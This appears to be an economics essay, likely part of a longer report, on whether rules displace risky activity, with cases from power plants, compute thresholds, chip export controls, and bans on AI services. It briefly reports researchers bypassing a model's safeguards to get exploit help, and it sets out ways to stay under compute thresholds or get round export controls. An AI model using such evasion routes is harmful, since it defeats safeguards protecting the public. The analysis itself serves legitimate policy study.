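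Corporate lending provides more direct evidence on h. Rustom Irani, Rajkamal Iyer and colleagues, in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), used a register of large loans that US supervisors keep. Banks with less capital kept smaller shares of the loans they arranged, especially loans with higher capital requirements, and nonbanks bought the shares they gave up. In the 2008 crisis, borrowers were less likely to get a loan renewed if its holders were nonbanks with unstable funding, and the prices of such loans swung more. The study traces how banks react to a shortage of capital. It does not estimate how much of shadow banking's growth each cause explains, as the 60 per cent figure does for mortgages. For nonbanks with unstable funding, h was probably above 1 in a crisis, when lenders' failures do the most damage.

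### Old plants that escape new rules

Lawmakers often exempt existing equipment from a strict new standard, because its owners would resist the cost of replacing it. This exemption, called grandfathering, gives the owner of an old plant a reason to keep it running instead of building a cleaner one.

An example with invented numbers shows when regulating only new power stations increases pollution. Without regulation, a utility would replace an old station that emits 4 units of pollution per unit of electricity with a new one that emits 2. A law requires new stations to emit only 1, but it also makes them more expensive, so some production stays at the old station. If more than a third of total production stays there, pollution is higher than without the law, because a third at 4 and two-thirds at 1 average 2.

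New Source Review, a provision of this kind in the US Clean Air Act, imposes strict requirements on new plants and on major changes to existing ones. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004) that it discouraged owners from modifying existing plants and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) that regulation left electric utilities with older equipment, but they did not detect a significant effect on emissions. Displacement seems to have occurred in both cases, but neither result establishes a backfire. Old plants are usually dirtier per unit of output, so h is above 1, but the data don't give a reliable estimate of d.

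The exemption was also incomplete, because state regulators imposed requirements on existing plants in non-attainment counties. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that power plants built before 1963 lost output and productivity in those counties, and that new plants opened after 1972 replaced most of the lost output. Production therefore moved from old plants to new ones, the reverse of what grandfathering should cause. This displacement was nearly complete but probably beneficial, because the newer plants were more efficient and more of them had pollution-capture equipment.

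New plants in non-attainment areas also have to pay existing plants to reduce their emissions. *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2025) uses this requirement to estimate the cost of controlling pollution. The payments give existing plants an advantage, but they also ensure that when a new plant adds emissions, other plants cut some of theirs.

Some utilities reacted before the main law existed. The first Clean Air Act, in 1963, gave the federal government only limited powers, but it was a sign that stricter rules would follow. Clay and colleagues report that utilities then built taller chimneys and tended to put new plants in counties without pollution monitors. A taller chimney spreads smoke over a wider area, which lowers nearby pollution readings without reducing emissions. In a study with data starting in 1970, these choices would look like normal behaviour,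 and part of the response would be missed. When Clay and colleagues dropped the years before 1965 from their data, the main law's estimated effects on power plants were no longer statistically significant.

### Fewer firms, faster change and risks that are hard to count

These studies could compare hundreds or thousands of plants, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. If two of them used their models more in-house after a law on public release, researchers could not easily tell the effect of the law from a change of strategy at one company. The firms that moved production most readily already owned another plant in the same line of business. Every large AI developer is in a similar position because it already runs models internally. The estimates of d for firms with several plants, from about 0.4 to 1, are therefore probably a better starting point for AI than an average that includes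 single-plant firms.

Regulated plants also took a couple of years to reduce their air emissions, and Curtis and colleagues warn that short studies can miss much of the leakage within firms. An AI developer could move faster because it can reassign chips from customers to its own staff without building anything, so displacement could be well advanced before anyone had a year of data. The cause would also be harder to establish, because use of AI has been growing rapidly. Air emissions at the plants Gibson studied were roughly flat before regulation, so a later drop was easy to see.

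The most serious difference is that researchers have no unit for measuring the risk that an AI model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Plants report pollution in pounds and lenders record loans in dollars, so economists could at least estimate d, even where h remained uncertain. An AI law could halve the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, or double it to 4 per cent, and in either case ten years would most likely pass without a disaster.

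## Limits on chips and on training compute

Governments cannot measure AI risk directly, but they can count the chips a company buys and ask how much computation went into training a model, and they have based rules on both. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, appeals to legislators because larger runs have generally produced more capable models and because developers can estimate it before a run starts.

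### What crossing a threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that developers should estimate the number of operations before the main training run and notify the AI Office if it is above this threshold. They must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of it, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

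California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act's duty to report on new models also applies to substantially modified ones. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, the act covers a company as soon as it begins a training run of that size, and the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties includes affiliates. A developer therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and removing models below the compute threshold from its scope, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

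Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use. Developers that exceed the threshold only take on duties, so their incentive to stay below it depends on how burdensome those duties are and how much worse a smaller model would be.

### Ways to stay below the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will train models just under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. How much computation a developer would have to give up depends on the size of the run it had planned. A developer planning 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut about a tenth and hardly notice the difference, while one planning 5 × 10²⁶ would have to give up four-fifths of its run to avoid some paperwork. The developers most likely to stay under the threshold are therefore those whose planned runs were only slightly above it, and their models would be almost as dangerous as the ones they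 gave up.

A company could also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a rule that counted only the new work would almost never apply. SB 53 adds fine-tuning compute to the original total, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The EU's test is whether the new work used more than a third of the original model's compute, which Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes as indicative. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the added compute is well below a third of the original. Regulators can still judge such a case individually. The European Commission (2025) expected few current modifications to reach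 the one-third threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

An American rule of January 2025 had a more worrying gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the rule put export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not on those of open-weight models. A developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the parameters, which would have made h very high. Few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid applying for a licence, though, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

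### Computation at the moment of answering

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the compute thresholds in force or proposed and found that all of them count training compute and none creates a duty based on inference compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how far this could undermine a threshold. Multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or five. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's line, and let it use 10,000 times as much compute per answer:

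24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above California's threshold. Ord cautions that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computation doesn't help, although developers have been raising it quickly. He adds that inference helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

The cost of each answer affects h. An answer that takes 10,000 times as much computation costs roughly 10,000 times as much, so the same chips can run far fewer copies of the model. For harms that need many copies, such as mass fraud, a small model that thinks for a long time is less dangerous than a large one that answers at once. The difference is much smaller for someone who needs only one good answer, such as the design of a weapon.

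### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was an early official statement of the argument that compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted.

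As it stands, this argument identifies a gap in the rules, not displacement. A small model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous with or without SB 1047. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and found none. Any dangerous ones were therefore below both the European and Californian thresholds, and biologists had been building models below those thresholds long before either law.

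Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". If people stopped worrying about small models because a law covered the large ones, the law would have caused some of the harm small models later did, even if no developer changed its plans. The veto message contains no evidence that this would happen. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires disclosure. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

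### Whether models bunch below a threshold

Economists who study taxes look for bunching, where unusually many people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate starts and unusually few report incomes just above it. If developers avoid a compute threshold, the training compute of their models should show the same pattern.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations has 33 entries, the latest from 2025. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, where there should be few models if developers were avoiding the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. But most of the six came out before the Act became law in August 2024, so their developers had little reason to avoid it. The list also leaves out models clearly below the threshold, where models would cluster if developers were avoiding it.

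The estimates are also rough. When developers don't disclose their training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could easily appear in the data at 2 × 10²⁵. The uncertainty is even greater at California's threshold. Epoch AI's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, but a comparison with two Chinese models in a forum discussion, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶, which is well above it.

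Better data might not settle the matter, because there are so few models. Suppose 30 models would otherwise split evenly around a threshold, and three developers each shrink one model to get below it. There would then be 18 models below and 12 above. But if each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 18 or more would fall below by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

Another, cruder comparison is between forecasts made before a rule and the number of models later built. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its conservative and aggressive scenarios. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Avoidance could explain a true number far below these forecasts, but so could developers finding better uses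 for their money, and by the end of 2025 there was good evidence that they had.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than expected

OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. But it probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in what extra training could achieve.

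Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pre-training, and then train it to do tasks well, which is called post-training. Most used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In late 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness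 at coding as a disaster.

Epoch AI doesn't name regulation as a cause, and the dates make it an unlikely one. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a federal order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom signed SB 53 after GPT-5 came out. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ applied from August 2025, but a model shrunk from GPT-4.5's size to that of other leading models would still have been above it. OpenAI may have expected a law like SB 53, but avoiding having to publish a report is a weak motive compared with saving $180 million.

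Capability moved into post-training and inference for commercial reasons, so a threshold based on training operations now captures less of it. This weakens the rule but doesn't make it harmful. Counting training operations can also give a misleading picture of a developer's total effort. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

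Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, while SB 53 was in force. If GPT-6 did use more compute, that would be further evidence that thresholds have little influence on the size of the models that developers build.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

Limits on chips are a better place to look for displacement because they have been in force since October 2022, they block sales outright, and manufacturers publish their chips' specifications.

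The bunching is obvious here. The first US rule restricted chips that exceeded set levels of both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted chips, apart from slower data exchange and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy chips close to those the rule was meant to deny them, so both d and h were probably high. The United States closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

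Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. These versions would not exist without the controls, so they easily pass the causal test. But a million H20s provide far less computing power than a million of Nvidia's best chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, by the time the United States restricted the H20 too in April 2025.

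### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship that year. Huawei's most powerful chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which came out in 2022.

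The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. US controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which limits how densely Huawei's manufacturer can pack transistors. In the two-activity model, displacement is weak when the cost of the free activity rises steeply. By restricting memory and machines as well as finished chips, the controls make domestic production a much worse substitute for imported chips.

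Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). US controls did not cause all of this growth. Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, as the Institute for Progress notes. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would also allow sales of the stronger H200. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia's chief executive said later that month that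 the approvals had come and production would restart. For part of this period, therefore, a Chinese rule kept American chips out of China. Beijing might not have adopted it if Washington hadn't shown that it could cut off supplies, but Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry since long before then.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimated that this could provide a quarter of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, but that was before the United States extended its controls to large rentals in November. The supply is large enough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the world's companies bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s between 2022 and 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent commercially.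 That is several times as much as China has at home, though most of it serves other customers.

Chip smuggling is a breach of the export controls rather than displacement, but it makes them less effective. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s entered China illegally through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number for 2025 was about three times that for 2024, after the United States had tightened the controls. Other estimates are compatible, including one from the think tank CNAS (2025) of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An independent sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

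### A rough displacement rate for chips

These figures allow a crude estimate of d. Epoch AI's numbers imply that by the end of 2025 China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, in addition to the 660,000 smuggled. If rentals made up a quarter of the total, they would add about 620,000. The estimate also requires the number China would have bought without controls. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, which suggests that China would have bought around 20 per cent of the 20 million.

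In the table, the bound channel is buying the full-strength chips that the controls restrict, including smuggled ones. The free channels are buying weaker legal chips, buying Chinese chips, and renting chips.

| China's share of world purchases without controls | Fall in the bound channel | d without rentals | d with rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.34 million | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| 20 per cent | 3.34 million | 0.36 | 0.54 |
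| 25 per cent | 4.34 million | 0.28 | 0.42 |

A d above 1 would mean that the controls left China with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. That is hard to believe, so 10 per cent is probably too low. The other rows may overstate d, because they assume that Huawei would have made no chips without the controls and they apply a forecast of rentals for the end of 2026 to a year earlier. On these assumptions, roughly a third to a half of the lost computing power came back by other routes, but this estimate is no more reliable than the guess about China's share.

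The value of h differs between the routes. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and the United States could extend its rule to rented chips because American technology was still involved. It has no such power over a chip that China makes entirely by itself. A unit of computing power from Chinese-made chips may therefore be worse for Washington than a rented unit, even if the two do the same work.

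Controls may also have made Chinese computing harder to observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that owners in China became more secretive to avoid attention from the United States, particularly if they were using smuggled chips. Its data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese capacity, but it finds that this share stayed fairly constant, so the secrecy affected outsiders' counts less than one might expect.

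### Whether scarcity made developers more efficient

The most common argument that chip controls backfired is that they led Chinese developers to get more out of limited computing resources. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes this argument, citing capable Chinese models trained on H800s and a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also describes adaptations, such as ways to serve more users at once from the same chips.

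The patent study covers companies that make chips, so it is weak evidence about companies that train models. Research spending was also rising across the whole industry. The evidence from models is more relevant. The forum discussion of pre-training gives an estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations each for training DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two strong Chinese models from 2025. That is a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier and was much less capable.

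But efficiency improved everywhere. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a sevenfold saving takes less than 18 months. OpenAI, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, also found a way to cut pre-training by a factor of about ten. To show displacement, one would have to show that Chinese developers became more efficient than they would have been with plenty of chips. They may well have, since scarcity is a strong incentive, but one can't tell from the models alone. Efficient methods also spread between countries, so an American developer with ten times the chips can benefit from a published Chinese technique.

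The other side has more direct evidence. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's leading AI computing power owned by companies had fallen to just over 5 per cent by the end of 2025, though its count leaves out smuggled and rented chips. A count from customs records, published in October 2026, finds that about 10 per cent of AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire cites Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* summarises his finding that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia.

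Both sides can be right, because developers can become more efficient when chips are scarce and still achieve less than they would have with more chips. The controls would backfire only if the extra efficiency outweighed the lost hardware, and the delay at DeepSeek suggests that it hasn't so far.

### What a small lag can and cannot show

Critics of the controls often point out that Chinese models are only months behind. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are also close behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, on models that can run on a personal computer.

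A lag of seven months doesn't show what the lag would have been without controls. It might have been the same, or Chinese developers might have been ahead. It is also easier to follow than to lead, because a developer that is behind already knows what is possible and can read published research, build on open models, or copy a rival's model through its outputs. These advantages would keep the lag small even if the controls had displaced nothing.

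The lag also reflects only the best models, while chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to an Epoch AI report of November 2026. A country could train one excellent model and still lack the chips to let most of its companies use it. When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months also means a larger difference in capability.

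Chip shortages could have moved some risk to open-weight models, a shift that the lag doesn't measure. A developer without enough chips to serve many customers has a reason to publish its model's parameters, because users then supply their own computing power. If the controls encouraged Chinese companies to do this, they led to more open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. But Meta also published its Llama models while holding some of the largest stocks of chips in the world, so a shortage is clearly not the only reason to publish.

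## Limits on access and use, and where users went

A company that can't buy chips may need years to find a substitute, but someone who loses access to one AI service can often switch to another the same day. Displacement should therefore be faster when a rule limits who may use a service or for what. Governments set some of these limits, and developers set others by refusing to serve a region or allow a kind of use. Both are external constraints for the customer.

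### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked mainly at releases, finished versions of a program that other people can download. Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to make a release on the first two working days of the ban, relative to similar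 developers in the other two countries. There was no clear difference from the third working day.

The 50 per cent drop is small in absolute terms, about 1.2 percentage points, because only about 2.4 per cent of these developers made a release on an average day. There was no clear change in three broader measures of their activity, or in any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers and adds Spain to the comparison. It finds no clear overall effect on the amount or quality of Italian developers' work, except that they resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because they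 had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in Italian developers' productivity. The ban probably caused a short disruption of uncertain size, almost certainly much smaller than a halving of all work.

Interest in workarounds rose quickly. The share of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), a common way around national blocks, was 52 percentage points higher than expected on the first working day, on a scale where 100 is the peak. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9 per cent on one measure and hardly at all on another. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that developers recovered because they had found ways back to ChatGPT. The decline in searches fits that explanation, but it would also have occurred if people had given up.

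Someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was evading the block but still using the bound channel, much as a smuggled chip breaches an export control. Displacement would mean moving to another AI tool, such as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which stayed available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on whether Italians used Copilot more, and they didn't directly measure the fall in ChatGPT use. The Italian case is therefore good evidence that the ban increased workarounds, but it doesn't establish the first two facts that a claim of displacement needs: a fall in use of the bound channel and a rise in use of an unconstrained one. For the regulator's purposes, the workaround was also about as risky as ordinary access, since OpenAI received the same personal data.

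### Age checks on adult websites

American laws on pornography allow a much better measurement of online displacement. Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites with a large share of adult content to verify that visitors are adults, and more than 20 other states have passed similar laws. The most popular site complied in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly all the other states when their laws took effect. Its largest rival, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and remained available.

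In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google searches to estimate how many people switched. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient result. They used states without an age-verification law to estimate how searches would have changed in the other states if those had not passed one.

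| Searches for | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | −51 per cent |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1 per cent |
| VPNs | +23.6 per cent |
| Adult content in general | +4.3 per cent |

The first two rows do not cancel out, because the complying site started with about three times as many searches as its rival. If the complying site had 300 searches and its rival had 100, the complying site lost 153 and its rival gained 48, so d is about 0.31. Lang and colleagues likewise calculate that the net reduction was about two-thirds of the direct one. The laws would have increased total harm only if a visit to the rival did more than three times as much harm as a visit to the complying site.

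This estimate of d could be too low or too high. The two sites have only about 40 per cent of the market, and smaller sites may also have gained visitors. Some people who stopped searching for the complying site may still have reached it through a workaround. But companies that complied have reported losing 80 per cent or more of their traffic. If that is right and the rival's gain was as measured, d is only about 0.2. Searches seem to be a reasonable stand-in for visits, because the two moved closely together for both sites between 2020 and 2025.

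With these qualifications, the case passes all three tests. Searches fell in the constrained channel and rose in an unconstrained one, and the timing across many states makes it hard to attribute the change to anything but the laws. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the laws probably reduced overall consumption.

The rival is at least as risky for a child, since it shows the same kind of material without checking anyone's age. Google's data also don't include the searchers' ages. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, has argued that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so these laws may restrict adults more than the children they are meant to protect. If so, d could be high among minors even if the average is low.

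### The Pentagon changes suppliers

The clearest case of a large AI customer switching suppliers began with limits a developer had set. Anthropic's usage policy had prohibited domestic surveillance and the development of weapons since June 2024. A year later, the US Department of Defense gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a model "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

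On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the department had typically given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon got six months to phase out the models already built into its systems, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026).

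Anthropic prohibited certain uses of its model, and the government then banned Anthropic as a supplier for all uses. Under Anthropic's limits alone, the Department could have kept using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and looked elsewhere only for the prohibited uses. The Department moved the rest of its work because of the government's ban.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department on the same day as the ban. Replacing Claude took much longer, partly because it was then the only AI model permitted to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. By 11 September, the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off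 Anthropic and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting in late March, but Anthropic had lost its legal fight over the label by 25 September, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

Smaller suppliers gained too. Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees, had built software for the US Marine Corps that reduces months of operational planning to about 15 minutes. Military Times' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reports that within weeks of the dispute the Marines wanted the software ready for combat operations in 2026, more than a year earlier than planned. EdgeRunner AI signed a contract that had been stuck for over a year. Its chief executive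 suspected a connection but said, "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up". If the dispute sped up such projects, the Department may end up using more AI than it would have with Anthropic, in which case d would exceed 1.

This passes all three tests as a claim about where the work went, but not yet as a claim about risk. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and these reports contain no evidence that the Department has used another company's model for either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Department had accepted the same restrictions from OpenAI, although Reason describes the contract as allowing all lawful use. Both could be true if the restrictions only forbid what the law already forbids. In that case, OpenAI's model would be riskier than Claude wherever the law permits something that Anthropic would have refused.

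### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

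Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order didn't cover American users, but their use also fell to zero. This is the opposite of displacement, because use stopped in a channel the order had left unconstrained.

It is harder to say whether the people who lost access moved to something riskier. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the easiest switch was probably to Claude Opus 4.8, which is older and less capable. Switching may have made no difference for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, h was about 1 for this task. However, Anthropic had an interest in making this claim because it wanted its product back, and the claim doesn't apply to more advanced attacks that weaker models can't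 carry out.

The available figures on use are indirect. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article from the summer, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable, and has since recovered. This suggests that Anthropic lost some business because of the suspension, but it doesn't show where that business went. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, its newest model, to approved partners, so customers could not simply switch to it.

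Press coverage at the time presented GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the main beneficiary. The suspension can't have led Z.ai to build the model, because training one takes much longer than three weeks. The suspension may have added to the model's popularity, but GLM-5.2 was also far cheaper than its American competitors. Price still mattered after the suspension. According to the same press article, businesses were soon spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than on Fable 5, although both were available.

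Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came, so few people can have come to depend on it. The case passes the first test because use of Fable 5 stopped. It doesn't pass the second or third without data on how much people used other models during those weeks and how much they would have used them anyway.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go automatically to Opus 4.8, a less capable model that Anthropic can still monitor. Anthropic therefore decides where displaced requests go first, but a user who gets no useful answer from Opus 4.8 can still try another company.

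### Regional bans and copied outputs

AI developers also exclude whole regions. OpenAI cut off developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024, and several Chinese companies immediately offered discounts or free usage to those who switched. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies anywhere that are mostly owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, including China. Both companies imposed these limits themselves, though US security policy surely influenced their decisions.

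The discounts show that Chinese companies expected to gain customers, but not how many moved. Causation is particularly hard to establish here because China had blocked ChatGPT before Italy did. Chinese users would have needed domestic models even if every American company had wanted to serve them.

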